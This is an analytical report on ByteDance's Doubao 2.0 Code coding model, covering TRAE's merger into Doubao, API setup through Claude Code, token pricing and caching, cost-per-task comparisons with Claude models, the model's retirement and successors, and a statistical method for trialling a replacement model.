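The main complaint was the model's high token use. PaperAgent warns that complex agent tasks can quickly exhaust a grant of 500,000 tokens and recommends a subscription for long projects. This is plausible for any coding agent. If the earlier twenty-step example continued, with each step adding 2,000 tokens to the context, the grant would run out during the 22nd step. The limit would matter less to someone using the free model inside TRAE, where waiting was the more likely problem.

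These accounts aren't enough to tell how satisfied developers were in general. PaperAgent chose impressive new projects, but according to ByteDance's own data, developers mostly wanted bugs fixed. A trial on ten old bugs from a team's own website would be much more useful, though less striking.

### TRAE's move into Doubao

On 24 August 2026, ByteDance moved the teams behind TRAE and Coze, its platform for building agents, into the Doubao organisation. Later releases contradict accounts that treated this as the end of TRAE, such as Amplifying's description of ByteDance as "winding down the standalone brand".

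华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service, reported in *TRAE、扣子并入豆包，字节将推统一办公品牌 "豆包工作"* that ByteDance would combine TRAE Work, an agent for office tasks, with Doubao's own office features. The TRAE editor and its command-line tool would continue as programming products under the Doubao brand. ByteDance told the news service that the change would not affect existing users' rights.

The next day, ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an office agent closely connected to Lark. In *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*, Lv (2026) confirms the merger of the teams and explains the commercial reason. China's big internet companies had spent heavily on consumer apps around the Lunar New Year, but many of the new users soon left, and those who stayed cost money to serve. The companies therefore turned to workplaces, where customers seemed more willing to pay.

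Releasebot's *TRAE Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records another update to TRAE on 1 September, which added a way to search tasks. ByteDance made a larger change on 9 October, when it combined its office agent and code editor, then called TraeWork and TraeCode, into one application named TRAE. According to TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into unified TRAE platform* (2026), the separate TraeWork service was to close on 23 October.

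TraeWork users had to install the new version and move their data, while the upgrade started automatically for TraeCode users. 凤凰网科技's *字节TraeWork与TraeCode合并，打造全链路开发平台* (2026) reports that chats, account data and credits would transfer. ByteDance released the new version in stages.

The merged application kept the code editor but no longer opened in it. According to DoNews, one developer complained on TRAE's official forum that the program now started in Agent mode, so he had to switch to IDE mode and select his project again each time. He wanted a setting for people who only write code. The change suggests that ByteDance no longer intended TRAE only for programmers.

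The same column tested whether TRAE still had an advantage over Doubao Work by giving both products 12 invented items of staff feedback, asking for an offline page to manage them, and then requesting changes.

| Round | Doubao Work | TRAE |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 3 min 45 s | 19 min 25 s |
| Requested changes | 4 min | 18 min 5 s |

Both products passed independent checks in both rounds. TRAE tested its page in a browser and fixed a missing label on an overdue item. Doubao Work skipped that step and still delivered a working page in about a fifth of the time. The test covered one small tool without user accounts or a live database, so it can't show which product is better for a program that people will change for months. The column also doesn't name the models behind the two products, so the slower times are not evidence against Doubao 2.0 Code.

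On 30 November, ByteDance released version 2.0 of TRAE宝, TRAE's personal assistant for developers. 快科技's *字节跳动TRAE宝2.0发布！开发者AI个人助理* (2026) reports that the assistant had moved from the user's computer to the cloud, so developers could assign it work and check the results from a phone.

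## Using the model through the API and what it cost

Outside TRAE, developers could use Doubao 2.0 Code through the API and pay by the token, or buy a subscription that included it for 40 yuan (about $6) a month. A long coding session cost about half a dollar, roughly an eighth of the cost of the same session with Claude Opus 4.5. Developers kept most of that saving on small bug fixes but could lose it on long jobs that often failed.

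### Connecting a coding tool

*豆包编程模型Doubao-Seed-Code深度体验,从零开始构建全栈项目的完整指南* explains how to connect the predecessor, Doubao-Seed-Code, to Claude Code. The steps for Doubao 2.0 Code were almost certainly the same apart from the model's name:

1. Open a Volcano Engine account and verify your identity, which takes about 15 minutes and requires an identity document. JadeGate, a model catalogue, adds that the account needs a Chinese phone number.
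2. In the console for Ark, Volcano Engine's model platform, request access to the model and create an API key, a secret string that tells the server whose account to charge. The guide recommends a separate key for each project.
3. Install Claude Code and set three environment variables. `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` holds Volcano Engine's Anthropic-compatible address, `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN` holds the key, and `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` holds the model's identifier.
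4. Start Claude Code in the project's folder and type `/status` to confirm which model it is using.

According to Volcengine's troubleshooting guide, *OpenClaw 接入火山 CodingPlan 实践指南*, the subscription accepted the model identifier `doubao-seed-2.0-code` but rejected `doubao-seed-2-0-code-preview-260215`, the dated form that developers used when paying by the token. The subscription also accepted `ark-code-latest`, but that identifier let the platform choose the model, so it was no use for testing Doubao 2.0 Code specifically.

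The same guide explains two common errors. Error 401 usually meant a wrong key in one of the settings files, and a 400 error about "max message tokens" meant that the session had exceeded the context window.

### What Anthropic compatibility covers

Claude Code normally exchanges requests and replies with Anthropic in a fixed format. Volcano Engine's address uses the same format, so Claude Code works with a ByteDance model without modification.

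This guarantees little about the quality of the work. Doubao 2.0 Code may use Claude Code's tools less skilfully than Claude does, as GPT models did worse outside OpenAI's own harness in CAIS's tests. ByteDance may have reduced the problem through training, since *Seed-2.0-code*, the model's page on the American host DeepInfra, describes it as reliable at using tools in Claude Code.

Services that accept the same API format can also differ in their features. With Anthropic's caching, the harness marks the text to store, while DeepInfra caches text automatically. A compatible endpoint could accept Anthropic's markers but ignore them, and the developer might not notice until the bill arrived. A short trial with an image, several tool calls and a long conversation would reveal most such differences.

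### The Coding Plan subscription

Volcano Engine launched its Coding Plan alongside Doubao-Seed-Code in November 2025, at 9.9 yuan for the first month. The plan later included Doubao 2.0 Code and models from other Chinese companies. BestHub's *One Subscription for All Top Chinese Coding Models* lists an introductory price of 8.9 yuan and support for Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Codex CLI, TRAE and several other tools.

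Doubao 2.0 Code was in the plan only briefly. By 17 August 2026, Volcano Engine had removed it, along with Doubao-Seed-Code and Seed2.0 Pro, according to jia.je's *AI Coding Plan*, a developer's running log of such subscriptions. The plan continued with newer models.

| | Lite tier | Pro tier |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | 40 yuan | 200 yuan |
| Requests per five hours | about 1,200 | about 6,000 |
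| Requests per week | about 9,000 | about 45,000 |
| Requests per month | about 18,000 | about 90,000 |

One instruction from the developer can lead to many requests. A bug fix that takes twenty steps uses about twenty requests, so the Lite tier would cover about 900 such fixes a month. A developer who used the full weekly allowance would run out of requests for the month after two weeks.

The plan was only for coding tools. It excluded scripts and batch calls, according to token-plan.pages.dev, a site that compares subscriptions. A company that wanted to run the model overnight on a thousand old bug reports would have had to pay by the token.

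### Context window and output limit

Doubao 2.0 Code had a context window of 256K tokens and could write up to 128K tokens in one reply. Puter and CloudPrice's *Doubao Seed 2 Code Preview* both list these figures, and several hosts list the same context window. The model accepted text, images and video, and replied in text.

Two listings disagree, but both have likely explanations. LLM Reference's *Doubao Seed 2.0* lists a 128K context window, which is probably the output limit entered in the wrong column. SmartBrain API lists an output limit of 256,000 tokens and charges 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, nearly twice the usual price.

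SmartBrain API's figures probably describe a different model. By 30 November 2026, the reseller was sending requests for Doubao 2.0 Code to `doubao-seed-evolving`, a newer ByteDance model with a 256K output limit. SmartBrain's prices also match CloudPrice's listing for Seed2.1 Pro after conversion to dollars.

### How request length and caching changed the price

Volcano Engine charged more per token for longer requests. 302.AI reproduces the official prices in dollars, and the table also includes two hosts outside mainland China. EmpirioLabs' *Seed 2.0 Code* lists its server region as Malaysia. All prices are per million tokens.

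| Provider and length of input | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine, up to 32K | $0.46 | $0.091 | $2.29 |
| Volcano Engine, 32K to 128K | $0.685 | $0.137 | $3.42 |
| Volcano Engine, 128K to 256K | $1.37 | $0.274 | $6.85 |
| DeepInfra, any length | $0.50 | $0.10 | $3.00 |
| EmpirioLabs, up to 128K | $0.40 | not listed | $2.40 |
| EmpirioLabs, 128K to 256K | $0.80 | not listed | $4.80 |

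The higher rate appears to apply to the whole request, since the output price also rises with input length. A request with 30,000 new input tokens would cost 1.4 cents before output, and one with 34,000 would cost 2.3 cents. Users could therefore save money by starting a new session for each job and keeping long log files out of the conversation.

Caching reduced the bill by much more. A model has to process all the text in a request before it can answer. The provider can store the result and, if the next request begins with the same text, reuse the stored part and charge less for it. This suits coding agents because they send much of the same text repeatedly. In the earlier twenty-step example, 380,000 of the 420,000 input tokens are repeats, or about 90%. In jia.je's tests of coding agents, cached input made up 90% to 95% of all tokens.

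The discount depends on the start of the request staying the same. A harness that put the current time at the top of its instructions would lose almost all of the saving, because every request would start differently. DeepInfra says that it does not guarantee cache hits and that a hit generally requires at least 1,024 tokens.

The model's price may also indicate its size. According to token-plan.pages.dev, Volcano Engine charged the same for Doubao 2.0 Code as for Seed2.0 Pro, at 3.2 yuan for input and 16 yuan for output in the lowest band. Seed2.0 Lite's input cost 0.6 yuan. DeepInfra describes the Code model as built on the "Seed 2.0 foundation model" with stronger code generation. A version of Pro with more training on programming would fit both facts, although ByteDance could have matched the prices for commercial reasons.

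### When hosts outside China offered it

Developers without a Chinese phone number had to wait at least a month for API access. ZenMux, a gateway to many companies' models, listed Doubao 2.0 Code on 20 March 2026, according to modelcompare.dev's *Doubao Seed 2.0 Code*. That catalogue wrongly labels the model a community derivative, so the date is a little uncertain. Puter dates the version on BytePlus, ByteDance's international cloud platform, to 28 March, which matches the date in its identifier, `seed-2-0-code-preview-260328`.

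DeepInfra offered the model by 2 May, when Inworld's *ByteDance/Seed 2.0 Code* advertised access through DeepInfra. OpenRouter's *ByteDance Seed* gives a release date of 12 August, five days before jia.je recorded the model's removal from the Coding Plan. ApXML gives the same mistaken date, probably copied from OpenRouter.

### The cost of a long session

The table compares the cost of a session with 2 million input tokens, 1.6 million of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens. It uses DeepInfra's prices for Doubao 2.0 Code and the commonly quoted rates for Claude Opus 4.5, which are $5.00 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25.00 for output.

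| | Tokens | Doubao 2.0 Code | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 400,000 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Cached input | 1,600,000 | $0.16 | $0.80 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.15 | $1.25 |
| Total | | $0.51 | $4.05 |

Opus 4.5 costs 7.9 times as much. The ratio would rise to 8.9 if Anthropic stored all the new input in its five-minute cache, because storing input there costs 1.25 times the normal input price.

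The session's cost also depends on the host. At Volcano Engine's prices, it would be $0.44 if every request stayed under 32K tokens, $0.66 if all of them fell in the middle band, and $1.33 if all fell in the top band. EmpirioLabs has the lowest list price for input, but without a discount for cached text, the session would cost at least $0.92 there. On DeepInfra, it would cost $1.15 if caching failed completely.

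The Coding Plan was much cheaper for regular users. Its Lite tier cost 40 yuan, which would have bought only about 9 to 13 of these sessions at Volcano Engine's API prices for the lower two bands.

### Failed attempts, extra turns and review time

A cheap session can still be expensive if it fails. If a developer repeats a job until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the expected cost is

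(cost of one session + cost of reviewing it) / success rate

ByteDance published no success rates for Doubao 2.0 Code, so the next table uses Seed2.0 Pro's instead. It assumes that every attempt uses as many tokens as the session above and that each review takes ten minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour, or $10.

| Job | Success rate, Pro and Opus 4.5 | Tokens only, Pro and Opus 4.5 | With review, Pro and Opus 4.5 |
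|---|---|---|---|
| One bug (SWE-bench Verified) | 76.5% and 80.9% | $0.67 and $5.01 | $13.74 and $17.37 |
| One release upgrade (SWE-Evo) | 8.5% and 27.1% | $6.00 and $14.94 | $123.65 and $51.85 |

For single bugs, Opus 4.5 costs less overall than the lower-priced model only if each review costs more than about $61, or an hour of the developer's time. For upgrades, it costs less once a review costs more than $1.11, or just over a minute of that time.

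An upgrade would probably use more tokens than this. With ten times as many, the break-even point would rise to about $11, but a developer would also need longer than ten minutes to check a change of several hundred lines. Retries also aren't really independent, because a model that has failed an upgrade once will often fail it again for the same reason, so the true cost for both models would be higher.

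Doubao 2.0 Code saves less money if it needs more steps than Opus 4.5 to finish the same job. At the prices above, the input for a twenty-step job costs $0.058 with Doubao 2.0 Code and $0.39 with Opus 4.5, or 6.7 times as much. If Doubao 2.0 Code needed forty steps, its input would cost $0.196, about half as much as Opus 4.5's, because every extra step sends the whole history again.

A company can measure all this on its own work by recording the tokens, attempts and minutes of review for perhaps twenty finished jobs, then comparing the cost per accepted change.

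### Was it really ten times cheaper?

ByteDance claimed that its tokens cost about a tenth as much as those of comparable models, which was true only in comparison with the most expensive rivals. JadeGate lists Seed2.0 Pro at $0.47 for input and $2.37 for output, almost the same as 302.AI's lowest prices for Doubao 2.0 Code.

| Rival | Input price | Output price | Times Pro's input price | Times Pro's output price |
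|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

On ByteDance's own benchmarks, Pro was close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and clearly behind Opus 4.5 at repairing software. It is therefore fairer to compare its price with a Sonnet model's, which was about six times higher. Even this comparison overstates the savings in long sessions, because it uses Pro's price for requests under 32K tokens. The gap is also smaller for cached input, which on DeepInfra cost a fifth of Opus 4.5's rate rather than a tenth.

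The developer's guide makes the same claim for the predecessor, Doubao-Seed-Code, citing an interactive English-learning website that cost 0.34 yuan to create. The claim was better supported for that model, whose lowest prices were 1.2 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output. A Sonnet model at $3 and $15 would have cost 13 to 17 times as much. Doubao 2.0 Code doubled the output price and more than doubled the input price.

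By November 2026 the newer model was no longer cheap. jia.je lists Claude Haiku 5.5 on OpenCode Go, a subscription for coding models, at $0.10 for input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output in requests of up to 100K tokens. The two-million-token session would cost about 8 cents with Haiku, or 9 cents if Anthropic's charge for storing text applied to all the new input.

### What to check before sending code

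Some Volcano Engine customers let ByteDance analyse their usage, and its data on coding agents came from records of whole sessions. These records can include the developer's instructions, every file the agent opened, the commands it ran and the results. Anyone who agrees to share them may be sharing a large part of a private codebase. Permission to analyse usage is different from permission to train a model on the code, so a company should look for separate terms on each.

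Before a team connects the model to private code, it should settle several points:

- Which company receives the code? An employer that has approved Claude Code has probably approved Anthropic as the recipient. Changing the address sends the same files to ByteDance or another host, although the program looks the same.
- Where are the servers? The address in the developer's guide is in Volcano Engine's Beijing region. BytePlus uses south-east Asia by default and also has a European address, according to TanStack's *BytePlus*, and a key for one region does not work in another. The team should confirm that its chosen region offers this particular model.
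- Does anyone else handle the request? Gateways such as OpenRouter forward requests to a separate provider. DeepInfra labels the model "Partner", which may mean that it does the same. Each company involved may have its own rules on storage.
- Do the terms allow training on requests, and how long does the provider keep them? OpenCode Go publishes both details for many of its models, and some of its cheapest prices apply only if the customer permits training.
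- Which model answers? SmartBrain API's substitution shows that a familiar name is not enough, so the contract or the provider's documentation should identify the exact version.

The team should also remove passwords and keys from the project folder first. An agent may open a settings file while debugging, and the harness will then send the file's contents to the provider with every later request in the session.

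## Moving to a successor after the model's retirement

Volcano Engine planned to retire Doubao 2.0 Code on 24 November 2026, a little over nine months after its release, according to LLM Reference. The catalogue lists ByteDance's recommended replacement as Doubao Seed Evolving, a general model that changes several times a month. The other obvious replacement is Seed2.1 Pro, also a general model.

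The retirement date comes from LLM Reference's catalogue, not from a Volcano Engine notice, and LLM Reference last updated the entry a week before that date. The reseller SmartBrain API had switched to Seed Evolving by 30 November, which is consistent with the plan. But it could have switched earlier or for its own reasons, so customers should still check the notices in their Volcano Engine account.

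### What happens to requests under the old name

A retired model name can return an error or route requests to a different model. An error is easier to deal with because someone notices it, while a silent switch can be confusing. For example, SmartBrain API's page uses the name Doubao 2.0 Code but describes its predecessor, Doubao-Seed-Code, and the answers come from Seed Evolving. The page also reports 100% uptime for late November, so a team that only watches for failed requests would see nothing wrong.

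Two other Chinese companies publish rules for moving customers off retired models. The *Deprecated Models List* from CloudBase, Tencent's development platform, warns that customers who had enabled a retired model move to a replacement automatically, possibly at a different price, while calls from customers who had never enabled it fail. From 1 June 2026, Xiaomi sent requests for its mimo-v2-pro model to a newer model at that model's price, and from 30 June the old name returned an error. The replacement for another Xiaomi model had different default settings, so an unchanged request could behave differently. Volcano Engine's customers should prepare for either an error or an automatic switch.

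Several hosts outside Volcano Engine have listed the model, but none of these listings proves that it was still running in December.

| Host | What it listed | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Doubao 2.0 Code at $0.50 for input and $3.00 for output | 17 November 2026, in LLM Reference |
| Atlas Cloud's *Doubao Seed API for Reasoning and Coding* | The Code preview beside Seed2.1 Pro | Undated, after June 2026 |
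| AIML API's *Dola-Seed-2.0 Code* | An active model at $0.65 for input and $3.90 for output | May 2026 |
| SmartBrain API | The old name, with answers from Seed Evolving | 30 November 2026 |

A developer can use the context window to check whether a host has replaced Doubao 2.0 Code. That model could take in 262,144 tokens, while modelcompare.dev's *Seed Evolving* lists its successor's window as about 1.02 million. The developer can send a 300,000-token document and ask for one fact from the beginning and one from the end, which costs about 27 cents at Seed Evolving's prices. If both answers are right, the host is not running Doubao 2.0 Code. If the host rejects the document, that is much weaker evidence that it still runs the old model, because a host may enforce the old limit on a new one.

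### Seed2.1 Pro, Turbo and Seed Evolving

ByteDance released Seed2.1 on 23 June 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Turbo. 第一财经's *字节跳动正式发布Seed2.1* (2026) reports that ByteDance added the models to Doubao and TRAE the same day, and to Volcano Engine's API. Unlike Seed2.0, Seed2.1 had no separate Code model.

Seed Evolving is the closest replacement for Doubao 2.0 Code. According to 智东西's *字节掀桌！豆包2.1成本暴砍80%，编程追平Claude Opus 4.7*, ByteDance aims it at heavy users of coding and agents and updates it two to four times a month. DoNews' *字节跳动上线豆包Seed 2.1系列大模型* (2026), an automatically generated brief, reports weekly updates. At these rates, Seed Evolving would have had between 10 and 22 updates by the day Doubao 2.0 Code was due to retire.

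| Model | Intended use | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.1 Pro | The most complex tasks | 6 yuan | 30 yuan |
| Seed2.1 Turbo | Frequent requests at lower cost | 3 yuan | 15 yuan |
| Seed Evolving | Coding and agents, with frequent updates | 6 yuan | 30 yuan |

These prices are per million tokens. Cached input for Seed2.1 Pro costs 1.2 yuan. Unlike Doubao 2.0 Code's prices, Pro's do not rise with the length of the request. The two-million-token session from the earlier cost comparison would cost 5.82 yuan (about $0.86) with Seed2.1 Pro. That is almost twice what it cost with Doubao 2.0 Code on Volcano Engine at the rate for short requests, and about a third less than at the rate for the longest.

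Volcano Engine advertised Pro as nearly 80% cheaper to use than Claude Opus 4.6. This session would cost $4.05 at Opus 4.5 rates, so the claim holds here if Opus 4.6 is priced the same.

### How good Seed2.1 is at coding

智东西 reports that Seed2.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.7 at programming, but in the table on ByteDance's own *Seed2.1* page, Pro trails Opus 4.7 on all four tests of coding and command-line work.

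| Benchmark | Seed2.1 Pro | Seed2.1 Turbo | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench (building a library) | 47.0 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 58.2 | 33.4 |
| ProgramBench (building a program) | 50.3 | 49.4 | 65.9 | 52.1 | 40.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 71.0 | 67.6 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 70.7 |
| SWE-Atlas (debugging) | 35.2 | 30.6 | 44.7 | 38.7 | 23.6 |

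The gaps on Terminal-Bench and ProgramBench are small enough to ignore, but the 11.2-point gap on NL2Repo-Bench is not. 智东西 writes that Seed2.1 Pro was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 on this benchmark but doesn't mention Opus 4.7's score. Pro's lead over GPT-5.5 is only 1.9 points on about a hundred tasks, which could easily be chance. The lead also depends on GPT-5.5's strangely low score. The older GPT-5.2 scored 49.3, which is higher than Pro's score.

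The score of 47.0 is still a large improvement over Seed2.0 Pro's 27.9 four months earlier. If the test conditions were similar, ByteDance had fixed much of the model family's weakness at building libraries.

The models still had much room to improve on ProgramBench. ByteDance gives three unlabelled numbers per model. The table above shows the last, which is apparently the average share of tests passed. The first, probably the share of programs that passed every test, is zero for every model except GPT-5.5, which has 0.5.

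Pro scored 59.8 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. 智东西 reports that this beat both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the claim of parity has some basis. Of these results, the SciCode score is the least relevant to most users of a coding editor, who are building web pages.

Code Arena's frontend leaderboard, which ranks models by people's preferences, is a better guide for them. According to ByteDance's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026), a preview of Seed2.1 came eighth with a score of 1539 and made the top ten in five of seven subcategories. ByteDance also had developers submit jobs from real repositories and compare the results without knowing which model produced them. The design is good, but the launch post describes the outcome only in general terms.

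#### The 18-hour chip design

At the launch event, Volcano Engine presented a run in which Seed2.1 Pro designed a small chip for neural-network arithmetic. The chip has a 16 × 16 grid of processing elements, so it can run up to 256 small calculations at once. The model wrote the design in RTL, code that describes how data moves through a circuit on each clock tick.

The run took about 18 hours and nine rounds of revision. It produced six core modules and more than 1,300 lines of code, which passed simulation and then recognised handwritten digits correctly. 智东西 reports that such a job usually takes three to five senior engineers several weeks.

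This is much longer than the worked examples ByteDance published for Seed2.0, and the nine rounds of revision suggest that the model could use test results to correct its own design. However, recognising digits is an easy final test, and a design can pass it in simulation and still be too slow, too large or too power-hungry to manufacture. Grids of this kind are also a standard textbook design, so the model had probably seen many in training. This was also a stage demonstration, and the number of other runs that failed was not disclosed.

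### Tan Dai's threshold for production work

At the same event, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said that a model is useful for production work only once its ability crosses a point of qualitative change. *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (心月, 2026) reports that Tan named Claude Opus 4.6 as the first model to cross that point in coding and agent work. Volcano Engine presented Seed2.1 Pro as having now crossed it too.

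The remark is awkward for Doubao 2.0, because ByteDance had promoted Seed2.0 in February as better supporting "production-level requirements". If Seed2.1 Pro's crossing of the threshold was news in June, ByteDance's best earlier model had presumably not crossed it, though the remark strictly establishes only that a rival crossed it first.

Tan's admission is limited evidence about Doubao 2.0 Code. He did not mention that model, he gave no test for the threshold, and he was selling a new product, which gave him a reason to describe the old one as falling short. Still, executives rarely credit a competitor with being first, and the admission is consistent with the model card, in which ByteDance had conceded a considerable gap to Claude in coding.

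### No newer coding model by December

ByteDance had not released a successor to Seed2.1 by 7 December 2026. It had planned Doubao 2.2 for August. 钛媒体's *独家｜字节豆包2.2推迟发布，Coding疯狂补课*, citing people close to the company, reports that ByteDance postponed the model to improve its programming, tool use and agent abilities. During part of July, ByteDance had released small changes to the models' coding features almost daily.

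More than three months later there was still no sign of 2.2, according to 钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿*. ByteDance had upgraded Seed2.1 Pro in September, and Zhu Wenjia, its head of post-training, publicly acknowledged that its language models were well behind those of the leading foreign laboratories. Doubao 2.1 Lite had also appeared by 12 November, when 每经网's *豆包工作接入更多模型 并推出限时额度优惠* (2026) described it as a lightweight model in the office agent Doubao Work. The same article reports that Doubao Work had added rivals' models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3, so a team changing models has little reason to consider only ByteDance's.

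### Does coding need its own model?

ByteDance appears to have decided that coding doesn't need its own team. In August it reorganized Seed's separate teams for text, speech, code and vision into four departments, one of which now handles reinforcement learning for reasoning, vision and coding together.

Tan gave a reason for this approach in June, when he called coding the core expression of a model's general ability and a key to complex agent tasks (财联社, *火山引擎总裁谭待：字节内部已大规模落地AI Coding生产流程*, 2026). An office agent often cleans up a spreadsheet by writing a short program, and a coding agent has to read requirements, interpret screenshots and plan a long job, none of which is specific to code. Training that improves one kind of agent should therefore help the other, so a company with limited computing power can train one large model instead of two.

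The main argument for a dedicated model is that it can be smaller, and so cheaper and faster, because it doesn't have to answer history questions or follow a video. Speed matters when predicting a developer's next edit, where a suggestion that arrives after two seconds is useless. ByteDance could also improve a separate model on its own schedule, whereas everyone had to wait for Doubao 2.2 while ByteDance worked on coding. At least one rival still had a dedicated coding model, as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7-Code was in TRAE's model list around June.

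A model with broader abilities does not necessarily write better code. Opus 4.7 is better at programming than Seed2.1 Pro, even though ByteDance reports that Opus 4.7 scores 22.2 on BabyVision, a test of visual perception, compared with 73.7 for Seed2.1 Pro.

For long agent jobs, the general model seems the better choice. Doubao 2.0 Code cost the same as Seed2.0 Pro, so it lacked the low price that usually justifies a specialised model. AIML API describes it as a version of the flagship fine-tuned for developers, although the company also says on the same page that ByteDance built it "from the ground up". If the first description is right, users lost little ability when it was merged back into Pro. They did lose a coding model that stayed the same for months.

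### How to run a migration trial

A team can find out whether a successor suits its work by giving both models the same finished jobs.

1. Fix the version. Use a dated identifier for each model if the host offers one, and write it down with the date of every run. "Seed2.1 Pro" alone is ambiguous because of the September upgrade.
2. Choose past jobs that have reliable tests, and include the old model's failures. If the team picks only jobs that the old model solved, the new one can tie or lose but never win.
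3. Restore each project to its state before the fix. Remove the later history as well, because an agent can find the answer there.
4. Run both models in the same harness, with the same instructions, tools, time limit and number of attempts. Keep the context limit equal at first, then test Seed Evolving's larger window separately.
5. Record whether the tests passed, the tokens of each kind, the number of turns and the minutes of review.
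6. Read the jobs on which the models disagree, especially those that only the old model solved.

The number of turns is best compared on jobs that both models solved, since a failed run may end early or continue to the limit. Once the old model is retired, the team may have to rely on its saved results. These are usable if the harness has not changed; otherwise, the trial measures the effect of the new harness as well as the new model.

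### An example with 60 tasks

Suppose the old model solves 36 of 60 tasks and the new one solves 42. The success rate rises from 60% to 70%, which looks like a good reason to switch.

| | New model solves it | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model solves it | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| Old model fails | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 60 |

Only the 14 tasks on which the models differ matter here, and the new model won 10 of them. If the two were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss. The two-sided sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 in either direction:

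*p* = 2 × [C(14,0) + C(14,1) + C(14,2) + C(14,3) + C(14,4)] / 2<sup>14</sup> = 2,942 / 16,384 ≈ 0.18

Here C(14,*k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* tasks the old model wins. Two equal models would produce a split at least this uneven almost one time in five, so the trial does not establish a gain. With 14 disagreements, the new model would have had to win at least 12 for *p* to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. The same net gain of six tasks would have been enough if the old model had won none, because a 6–0 split has a *p* of 0.03.

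The models may still differ. Even if the new model wins ten of every fourteen disagreements in the long run, a trial with 14 disagreements would detect the difference only about 19% of the time. If the trial were doubled to 120 tasks and the proportions held, the split would be 20 to 8, with a *p* of about 0.04.

When the old model is being retired, it is more useful to ask how much worse the new one could be. The approximate standard error of the 10-point gain is √(14 − 6²/60)/60, or 6.1 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 22. A team could reasonably switch on that evidence, but it should first look at the four tasks that only the old model solved. If all four involve changes to a database, the average does not show a problem that will matter a great deal to whoever maintains the database.

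The new model can cost more or less per solved task than the old one, depending on whether review is counted. If each attempt costs $0.66 in tokens with the old model and $0.86 with the new one, the token cost per solved task is $1.10 and $1.23, respectively. If each attempt also requires $10 of review, the totals are $17.77 and $15.51, so the new model is cheaper. That saving depends on the same unproven gain of six tasks.

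### When the model changes during the trial

Seed Evolving is harder to test because it gets two to four updates a month, so each version lasts roughly one or two weeks. A ten-day trial could begin on one version and finish on another, and its score would mix results from both. If ByteDance keeps no older versions available, nobody can repeat the trial later to check a surprising result.

The best way to limit the effect of a model changing during the comparison is to run all 60 tasks within a day or two, alternating between the models. Repeating the first ten tasks at the end may reveal a change, but only a large one, because agents' results vary so much between runs.

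Testing every update can produce false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of one, ten updates with no real change would produce at least one alarm about 40% of the time. After an alarm, the team should therefore run a second set of tasks before changing anything.

Small declines are harder to catch. A one-point loss is too small to detect in a 60-task trial, but ten updates that each lose one point add up to a ten-point loss. A team should therefore keep the results of the first version it accepted and compare every later version with those, not just with the previous version's.

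For unattended jobs, such as overnight repairs, a dated version of Seed2.1 Pro is probably the safer choice even if Seed Evolving is sometimes better. A developer who reviews every change can tolerate week-to-week differences in Seed Evolving's behavior and gets the improvements sooner.
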